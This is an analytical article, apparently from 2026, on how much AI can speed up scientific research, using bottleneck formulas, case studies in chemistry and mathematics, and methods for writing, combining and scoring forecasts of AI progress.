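| 5–12 October | Press accounts don't describe this week | 7 days |
| 12 October | Maria plans 384 experiments | 30 minutes |
| 12–14 October | Chemists adjust the plan, and the robots start | 2 days |
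| 14–20 October | Robots run the experiments, and Maria's models analyse the data | 6 days |
| 20 October–1 November | Chemists find the fault and run their own checks, then the robots run two more rounds | 12 days |

Planning the 384 experiments took 30 minutes, or 0.07% of the month, so a model that planned them instantly would have saved almost no time. If only the first three days and the planning were machine thinking, an infinitely fast model would have made the project 1.1 times faster. If the six days of experiments and analysis were also entirely machine thinking, which they can't have been, the project would have been 1.4 times faster.

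The robots' capacity doesn't seem to have set the pace either. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* advertises a capacity of 12,000 reactions a week, so the first round used about 3% of a week's capacity. The earlier project with GPT-5.4 is clearer evidence. Maria ran 10,080 reactions for it, according to R&D World, which is about six days' work at the advertised capacity. But Molecule.one's co-founder Jastrzębski says in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the project took three months from idea to finished preprint. Most of that time must have gone into something other than running reactions, unless the laboratory was much slower then.

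The slow steps in October were probably preparing the chemicals, waiting for reactions and measurements, and recovering from the failed first round. The chemists had adjusted the plan before it ran but missed the clash between two ingredients. After diagnosing it, they did some confirming experiments themselves before handing the work back. If anyone had correctly guessed the problem on 12 October, that one guess might have saved the eight days up to the end of the analysis, making the project about 1.4 times faster. The most generous estimate of the speedup from an infinitely fast model is the same.

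Measured from the start to a public preprint, the October project may have been about 1.5 times as fast as the earlier one. Molecule.one calls it a 31-day sprint, which makes it look three times as fast, but the company announced the result on 30 November, 59 days after the start. The two projects also had different goals.

Running many projects at once looks more promising than speeding up one. According to UA.News, the October preprint suggests that such systems could eventually run thousands of research cycles in parallel. The three rounds in October used 487 reactions, so by number of reactions alone, a laboratory with Molecule.one's advertised capacity could handle about a hundred such projects a month. Thousands would need dozens of laboratories. People diagnosed the failures in October, so thousands of projects would also need a way to diagnose thousands of failures.

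### What researchers do with the time they save

A survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech suggests that many researchers face the same problem. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes the study, which surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and examined 15 million conversations with Gemini. Respondents said AI saved them about seven hours a week. But 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

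Google paid for at least part of this study, since its economist Mihai Codreanu co-led it. Google sells Gemini, so it benefits from a large estimate of time saved. It has less to gain from a finding that the time saved doesn't lead to discoveries, though that finding also helps explain why the discoveries haven't been made.

Saving seven hours a week is a modest speed-up. Someone who works 45 hours a week would do the same work in 38, which is 18% faster. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of those hours checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already account for this checking, the speed-up falls to 13% for someone who spends exactly a quarter of the saved time on it.

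These are also the researchers' own estimates, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers, who thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

The backlog of untested hypotheses is a better guide to the pace of research than the hours that tasks take. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its scientists think of twelve. The backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of new hypotheses to 24, the backlog grows by fourteen a month, but the laboratory still tests only ten. The extra hypotheses help only if someone can pick a better ten to test. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's Co-Scientist, told R&D World in October 2025 that the constraint was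 shifting from running experiments to choosing them. By July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) was calling validation the new bottleneck.

Codreanu told Gamble that the survey didn't assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth testing. About half the survey respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If so, some of the saved time may go into less important results, and a count of finished projects would overstate the progress.

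OpenAI's study gives estimates for separate tasks, which fit the formula better than a total for the week. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that 251 scientists said coding would take about three times as long without ChatGPT, and coming up with ideas about twice as long. If coding takes up 20% of a project and ideas 10% (invented shares), the whole project becomes 1.2 times as fast. About half the scientists still expected AI to bring some discoveries forward by three to six years. They had chosen to join a free ChatGPT programme for academics, so they were probably keener on AI than most. The study also hadn't yet been peer reviewed.

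### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of the formula. Charles Jones, who helped measure the falling productivity of chip researchers, calls the steps that hold back a whole process "weak links". With Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In this kind of model, the overall speed-up is

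((1 − s) + s × k^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ describes how easily more of one step can make up for less of another. When ρ is −1, the formula is Amdahl's, and speeding up 70% of the work tenfold gives an overall speed-up of 2.7. If the steps are harder to substitute and ρ is −3, the overall speed-up is only 1.5, and a faster AI barely raises it. As ρ approaches zero, the speed-up approaches k^s, which is 5.0 here, and the ceiling disappears. Economists who expect bottlenecks and technologists who expect an explosion disagree largely about ρ, which nobody has measured well for science.

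AlphaFold 2 shows how a large advance on one task can speed up a whole project only slightly. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that finding a protein's structure used to take months or years of costly experiments. In July 2021, predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins became freely available. But if finding the structure took one year of a twelve-year drug project, getting it instantly would make the project only 1.09 times faster. AlphaFold 2 could have a larger effect by enabling projects that nobody would have started before, which the formula leaves out.

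The best reply to the weak-link argument is that good thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. In a 2024 model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, a scientist searches an enormous set of possible designs, AI predicts which are most likely to work, and the scientist tests the most promising first. Better predictions shorten the search even if each test takes just as long. The model also supports the weak-link argument, because the gains may not appear unless somebody invests in enough testing capacity.

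The formula can include this. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. If AI raises the probability to q, the speed-up per success is

(q/p) × 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose one attempt in ten used to succeed and AI raises this to two in ten. The 2.7 then doubles to 5.4, which is above the supposed ceiling of 3.3. There is still a limit because the success rate q can't exceed 1, but with a starting rate of one in ten, that limit is ten times the supposed ceiling.

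So the ceiling depends on how well a human or machine can predict the result of an experiment. The October project's success rate rose sharply after the first round, but most of the information behind that improvement came from failed experiments and the chemists' tests on them. A better thinker could have skipped those experiments only if existing knowledge was enough to predict the clash.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

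In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks how much more an already intelligent scientist could achieve with more intelligence. Economists ask a similar question about labour or land, and he suggests treating intelligence the same way and looking for what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful.

He lists several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics when it needs a bigger accelerator. Some systems are so chaotic that even a superb predictor can't forecast them far ahead. People impose limits through laws, trial rules and their own reluctance to change, and physical laws set limits that nobody can remove.

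Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He argues that AI will gradually find ways around most of the limits, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments. He also thinks most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, many of them tools. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If clever people could have seen this earlier, more intelligence would have saved decades even with experiments running at the same speed.

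The CRISPR example is persuasive, but Amodei is judging how foreseeable the discovery was when he already knows the outcome. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of a great many puzzling observations in bacteria, and he doesn't count the ones that led nowhere. His business also depends on high returns to intelligence. A tenfold speed-up could happen, but only if AI shortens or avoids nearly all the slow steps, or greatly improves the choice of what to test.

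### When the output of research is a better researcher

AI research differs from other research because its results can speed up the next piece of research, as when a better model helps build its successor. Whether this leads to runaway acceleration depends on how much each improvement raises the pace of research and how much more work the next improvement takes.

Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software multiplies the pace of research by g, and the next doubling takes d times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes d/g times as long as the one before. If g is larger than d, progress keeps accelerating without additional people or chips. If g is smaller than d, the feedback still helps, but progress slows down unless somebody keeps adding resources.

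In Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, research effort rose 18-fold over roughly 21 doublings, which implies that d was about 1.14. The table assumes that d is 1.2 for AI software and that the first doubling takes eight months. It compares a laboratory where AI does all the research with one where AI does 70% of the work, starting at human speed, and the other 30% consists of human decisions and waiting for experiments. In both, each software doubling also doubles the speed at which AI does its share.

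| Doubling | AI does everything | AI does 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 6.4 |

In the first laboratory, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. Some limit that the calculation leaves out would stop them, but progress could be very fast before then. In the second, progress accelerates for a while and then slows, because the AI has less and less left to speed up. Both laboratories look alike at the beginning, so early acceleration is weak evidence that the process will sustain itself.

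The remaining 30% could shrink if AI took over more of the decisions or learned as much from smaller training runs. But software alone can't increase the number of chips available for experiments, and a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one.

Anthropic's automation index measures something close to s. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an outside check would be valuable. The company also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

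These two findings are consistent because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If the 26% is a share of working time, doing only that work instantly would make research 1.35 times faster, and doubling the pace this way would require a share of at least 50%. But if Claude did its 26% ten times faster and made everything else 1.5 times faster, research would be 1.9 times faster overall. Forecasting the pace from the index therefore requires knowing how much Claude helps with the other 74%.

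METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had very roughly doubled. That may have been a burst that Anthropic wouldn't count as sustained, or METR may have measured progress differently. Neither METR's finding nor Anthropic's separates the effect of automation from that of more staff and chips. To show that feedback was responsible, someone would have to show that progress rose more than the added staff and chips can explain.

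The time horizons measured in November are consistent with some acceleration, but not much. The doubling time fell from four months to 3.6, which means progress is about 11% faster, but METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. If the core ideas that people still supply at OpenAI limit the pace of research, handing more of the coding to agents will speed it up less and less.

### Which fields may speed up first

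AI can probably raise the pace of research soonest in fields where people can check a result quickly and cheaply. Codreanu expects faster progress where researchers can test a hypothesis entirely on a computer, though they may still run short of computing power and good data. Quick, cheap checks also help because companies can use them to train models by trial and error.

To calculate the effect of the delay, suppose that in every field people take 60 days to work out what to try next, and AI cuts this to one day. The thinking times below are invented, and so are the delays, except the one for chemistry, which is the eight days from the plan to the analysis in October.

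| Field | Way of checking | Delay | Speed-up of one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computer checks a formal proof | 1 day | 31 |
| Machine learning | Train and test a modest model | 3 days | 16 |
| Chemistry | Robots run a set of reactions | 8 days | 7.6 |
| Clinical medicine | Trial in patients | 3 years | 1.05 |
| Theoretical physics | Wait for a new instrument | 30 years | 1.005 |

Mathematics should therefore speed up first, as it already seems to have done in 2026. Its next bottleneck may be how fast mathematicians can read new results. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, and although a computer can confirm that a proof is correct, mathematicians have to decide whether the theorem matters and work out how to use it.

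Machine learning comes next, if a small experiment is enough to test an idea. When researchers have to confirm an idea in one of the largest models, a single training run can take months and cost many millions of dollars. With a delay of 100 days, the speed-up in the table falls from 16 to 1.6, well below the speed-up for chemistry. Chemistry varies in a similar way. Robots can test a new reaction in days, but a new drug has to go through trials.

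Faster thinking barely speeds up clinical medicine. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses Robin, an AI system that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin did in hours what would normally take a team weeks or months. If it saved three months and the treatment then needs eight years of development, the total time falls by about 3%.

Choosing better treatments could help much more. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients, so doubling that rate would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials. Trials of better drugs can also be shorter, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei gives the example of the Covid vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in July 2020 and had clear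 results by November, because the vaccine was about 95% effective and the disease was widespread. But a trial that measures survival at five years takes five years, however good the drug is, unless regulators accept an earlier sign that it works.

Different parts of theoretical physics belong at opposite ends of the list. AI can check a calculation within an accepted theory about as quickly as it can check mathematics, so that kind of work may speed up early. Testing a new claim about nature may have to wait until someone builds the right instrument. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, after building an accelerator large enough to produce it. The effects of quantum gravity should become obvious only at energies far beyond any accelerator that people know how to build. AI could produce many consistent theories without bringing physicists closer to knowing which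 is true, unless one of them explains something already in the data, as general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

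## Stating a forecast and checking it against events

A prediction that AI will speed up mathematics before medicine can't be proved wrong unless the forecaster specifies by how much, by when and who decides. "AI will make a major discovery by 2030" has the same problem. An enthusiast could argue that it came true in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures, and a sceptic could deny it in 2031 on the grounds that people chose every problem the AI solved.

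### Writing a question that people can settle

Forecasters call the written rule for settling a question its resolution criteria. The criteria should name the result, how much the system must do alone, who judges, and the deadline. The vague claim could become:

- A system finds something in chemistry, biology or physics that two laboratories with no ties to its developer then reproduce. At least three of five judges rank the finding among the ten most important in its field that year.
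- People give the system a field, a budget and a laboratory. After that they may handle materials and veto dangerous experiments, but they may not suggest hypotheses or diagnose failures. The developer publishes the complete log.
- The question's author names the five judges in advance, and none of them has financial ties to an AI company.
- The developer announces the finding by 31 December 2030, and the judges decide by the end of 2032, which gives other laboratories time to repeat the work. If the log is incomplete or fewer than three judges agree, the answer is no.

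The second condition is close to the rule of the Nobel Turing Challenge, which requires the AI to oversee the whole project, from generating hypotheses to analysing data (Semafor, *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict*, 2025).

Testing the criteria on a past case is a good way to find gaps. The October nitrogen-removing reaction clearly does not meet them, because chemists diagnosed why its first round failed. If the criteria allowed people to diagnose failures, the reaction would come much closer to passing, and a forecaster could reasonably consider the looser criteria several times as likely to be met.

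Experts can interpret a loosely worded condition differently, as they did in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of joint work with AI, while one with a low forecast pointed out that the criteria required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Many of the low forecasters also took into account the Clay Mathematics Institute's rule of waiting at least two years after publication before awarding a prize.

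Since September 2026, AI companies and their staff have claimed full or partial solutions to three of these problems, and each claim tests a different part of the criteria. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system with a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also credits AI, but the summary beneath it credits mathematicians at OpenAI. A month later, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues showed that the computer-checked proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, but Hansen thinks the computer-checked version solves the problem. Whether the claim meets the criteria could therefore depend on whether they require a correct paper or only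 a correct proof.

OpenAI next claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is only the first of the prize problem's two parts. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, although they do not claim to fully understand its 1,147 pages. OpenAI had convened the physicists' committee. The first part alone doesn't solve the prize problem, but it might count as substantial assistance if somebody later completes the second.

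On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, but the same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team has yet reported confirming that the statement the computer checked is the real Riemann hypothesis. The two articles may be describing different checks. If a forecasting question doesn't say who will judge the outcome, forecasters can disagree about which check counts.

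Even if all three claims hold up, someone who expected a prize by 2027 would be wrong, because the two-year wait for the earliest claim can't end before September 2028.

### A correct number with the wrong description

People can also misread a well-specified question after forecasters have answered it. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI does years of research in days and independently develops new cures for cancer. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Readers pointed out the difference, and the institute corrected the wording.

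The two descriptions can differ greatly. An average of 23% could mean that every expert was certain exactly 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario, and so saw no chance of a majority picking it. It could also mean that every expert saw a 46% chance that half the panel would pick it and a 54% chance that nobody would. Even without a new cure for cancer, the rapid scenario could be the best match if the slower scenarios matched less well.

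A forecaster can avoid this mistake by writing out the full sentence that the number completes and repeating it whenever they quote the number. Short summaries can cause a similar mistake. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting company Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post about a later survey lost the nuance of the full report.

### Combining estimates that disagree

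Suppose an estimator uses three methods to get a probability for the question about a major discovery. Counting missing ideas gives 15%, a survey of experts gives 40%, and extrapolating time horizons gives 70%.

The simple average is 42%. The main alternative is to average the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. The three estimates have log odds of −1.73, −0.41 and 0.85. Their average is −0.43, which converts back to 39%.

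The two averages are close here because none of the estimates is extreme. If the first method had given 1% instead of 15%, the simple average would be 37% but the log-odds average only 20%. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. Giving the two steps equal weight makes sense if whoever said 1% had good reasons for ruling out 2%. If they only meant "very unlikely", the log-odds average gives their estimate too much influence. A single estimate of 0% would make the combined estimate 0%, whatever the other estimates were.

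An estimator can also give more weight to methods that have been more accurate in the past. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for events that occurred and 0 for those that didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the three methods, in the same order, have past scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and each gets a weight proportional to one divided by its score. The weights are then 18%, 27% and 55%, and the combined estimate is 52%. With the scores reversed, the combined estimate is 32%.

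Track records in this field are too short to support such large adjustments. A 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. With so few results, luck can change a score substantially. For example, a method that gives 30% to each of three events scores 0.09 if none of them happens and 0.22 if one does. Giving methods roughly equal weights is safer until dozens of questions have been resolved.

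Averaging also makes sense only if the methods share much of their evidence. If three methods each moved from 50% to 70% because of independent evidence, the combined estimate should be 93% rather than the average of 70%. In practice, most methods rely on the same few trends, so the combined estimate should usually be much closer to the average.

Before combining the results, the estimator should check that the methods estimate the same thing. Time horizons mostly measure execution, while the count of missing ideas is about conceptual work. If the 70% is the chance that machines will be able to do the execution and the 15% is the chance that they will be able to do the conceptual work, a discovery that needs both can't be more than 15% likely.

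### Scoring old forecasts

In a talk in November 1957, published the following year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The deadline passed without one. They did not define "important" or "discover", so the size of their error depends on how those words are read. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that theorem was important enough, the prediction was about 28 years too early. If the result must be one that leading mathematicians consider major, the first might be the 2026 result on the unit distance problem, which makes the error 58 years. Since people posed both problems, a strict reader of "discover" could say that neither counts.

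They also gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. If they had been 90% confident, they would have scored 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored with a forecast of 50%.

The LEAP panel made the opposite mistake. In late 2025 it forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

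That miss looks less dramatic because the test was small. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the test had 15 hard problems, so 33% means five solved. The best earlier models had solved only one each, though together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time by luck. The experts were wrong about the score, but 15 problems are too few to measure precisely what difference in ability the gap between 14% and 33% reflects.

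Other recent forecasts also expected slower progress than occurred. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. In June 2025, the president of the Clay institute said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems, 15 months before OpenAI announced a proof for one of them. Demis Hassabis came closer in January 2025, when he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, within a year or a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI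 announced its proof 20 months later.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics. But forecasts that AI would soon broadly replace people have mostly been too early, from Simon's in 1965 to Anthropic's for early 2027, which looks likely to fail.

The recent pattern is also partly an illusion. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true early, but it can't fail before 2040. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening in the next 15 years. After two years, about seven will have happened, and because only those questions have resolved, the panel will look too cautious. Measuring bias fairly requires waiting until a deadline passes and then counting every question that had that deadline.

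Sarma and colleagues find that estimated arrival dates for human-level AI have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date moved 13 years closer between two rounds held a year apart. Forecasters who expect to revise in a particular direction should make some of that revision now.

### Current forecasts and what they define

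The table uses the most recent forecasts with a published definition. The AGI forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The researchers' dates come from the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite.

| Who and when | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | About 30% in 2030, up from 3% in 2022 |
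| LEAP experts, 2025 | Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 5% in 2030, 25% in 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 45% in 2040 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
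| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Median 2116 |

LEAP uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If experts give that an 80% chance, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving moves to about 2057, based on interpolating between their published dates. The last two rows show how much definitions matter. One question was about tasks and the other about whole occupations, and the answers were 69 years apart, even though neither question required businesses to have adopted the machines.

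OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about when a slow extrapolation of time horizons reaches one working month. A target isn't a forecast, because it comes without a probability, and a company may set an ambitious target to motivate its staff or attract investors.

In 2025, a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of rapid acceleration from eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Rapid acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective computation (including gains from better algorithms) would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the two-year period. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

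The participants then gave new probabilities, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, about a 2.5-fold increase in odds. Most of the disagreement disappeared. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

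The two groups still disagreed about consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme events more than an 18% chance, and the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. One such event was world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The gap didn't close when they assumed that AI progress had accelerated. There were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have come out differently. METR also warns that the experts don't represent the field.

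In the LEAP survey, several sceptics argued that Millennium problems need new concepts, and that AI only applies known techniques. The Yang–Mills proof partly supports them. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, told Mint that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban might have finished the job by the 1990s. Witten knows of nothing similar to build on for the second half of the problem, and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off". That forecast would be worth scoring if he added a date. But a sceptic who accepted this account in 2025 and concluded that AI would make no headway on these problems would still have to explain the Yang–Mills proof.

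### Whether AI systems can forecast science

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on general questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025, and the remaining gap could easily be chance. Planners deciding what to fund also need answers to conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI did significantly worse on these about a year ago.

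Science seems to be harder to forecast. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026 in leading journals, widely read AI papers and records of benchmark scores. They turned these into 17,429 questions about whether an advance would happen, which of several approaches would work, how to design a solution, or in what month the result would appear. They then tested six models, separating advances that appeared before each model's training cutoff from those that appeared after it.

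GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, picked the right approach 79% of the time on advances after its cutoff, when guessing would score 25%. When it had to propose its own method, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists did. All six models scored between 45% and 53% at predicting whether an advance would happen, about as well as a coin toss. Always answering no would have scored 57%. The models also predicted dates too late, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the older GPT-4o.

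The first result is the most convincing. The yes-or-no result probably measures more than foresight, because GPT-5.4 scored about 50% even on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about. Many of the "no" questions are slightly altered versions of real findings, and the models may have had trouble telling the altered versions from the real ones. The questions are also unusually specific. A sensible forecaster would say no to almost any precise claim about a particular drug in mice, but over 40% of the answers are yes because Wu and colleagues started from advances that had happened.

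The dates have a similar problem, a form of selection on success. Suppose a discovery is equally likely to come in any of the next 60 months, so the best single guess is month 30. If a test includes only discoveries from the first 20 months, their average date will be about month 10, and even the best possible forecaster will seem to guess about 20 months too late on average. Wu and colleagues also found that always guessing the average date of the advances beat every model, but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

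They have also started asking about events that haven't happened yet, which avoids this selection. In one early case, the best score on a test of computer use was 79.6% in April 2026, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

People correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 AI advances, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o given the same information. But many of the advances had already happened when people answered, and some people may have known the outcomes even though they were told to skip anything they recognised. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models.

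*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI research, using 98,000 papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In one of its seven tasks, a model receives the earlier papers that most influenced a new one and must write the new paper's title and abstract. Another model scores the similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.6, or 5.9 when it could search the earlier literature. A randomly chosen influential paper would score 4.3 and a reworded copy of the real abstract would score 10, so GPT-5 covered about a quarter of the distance between them.

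That task leaves out much of the difficulty, because somebody has already chosen which papers to build on. GPT-5 also graded its own output, although Ajith and colleagues found similar rankings with other judges. In another task, the best simple statistical method for predicting which topics would grow explained only 17% of the variation. When Ajith and colleagues simulated a whole year of research, the artificial papers were less varied than real ones and increasingly resembled each other. A forecaster could therefore use a model to list plausible approaches, but should be wary of its dates and of any suggestion in its output that research will converge on a few ideas.

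### Observations that should change an estimate

Forecasters should decide in advance what would change their minds, because hindsight bias will affect any judgement they make afterwards. For each possible observation, they estimate how likely it would be if the answer to the question is yes, and how likely if it is no. If they later see that observation, they multiply their odds of yes by the first estimate divided by the second.

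Suppose the estimated probability of a major discovery by 2030 is 40%. The two middle columns are rough judgements that readers should replace with their own, and the last two follow from them.

| Observation | Chance if yes | Chance if no | New estimate if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, a system diagnoses its own failed experiments and outside laboratories reproduce the result | 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% |
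| By the end of 2028, a large vintage model with a 1906 cutoff and no hints finds that gravity and acceleration are locally the same | 30% | 10% | 67% | 34% |
| By the end of 2028, outside auditors find that AI does over half of the AI research at a leading company | 70% | 45% | 51% | 27% |
| By the end of 2027, AI completes software projects of several weeks alone | 95% | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| By the end of 2027, another hard benchmark with checkable answers saturates | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
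| By the end of 2027, the doubling time of METR's horizons lengthens to over eight months | 10% | 25% | 21% | 44% |
| By the end of 2028, outside laboratories fail to reproduce at least half of the AI discoveries they test | 15% | 45% | 18% | 51% |

Sarma and colleagues suggest the software projects and the share of AI research as triggers for governments to reconsider their plans. Neither trigger would raise this estimate much, because both are fairly likely even if AI makes no major discovery alone by 2030. Failure to complete the software projects would change the estimate far more, because it would mean that a trend many forecasts rely on had stopped.

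A forecaster who makes several of these observations shouldn't apply every row in full. If AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, for example, auditors are more likely to find it doing most of a company's AI research, whatever happens in chemistry or physics. The forecaster then has to estimate the chances of the second observation given that the first has already happened, which usually makes the second one's effect on the forecast smaller.
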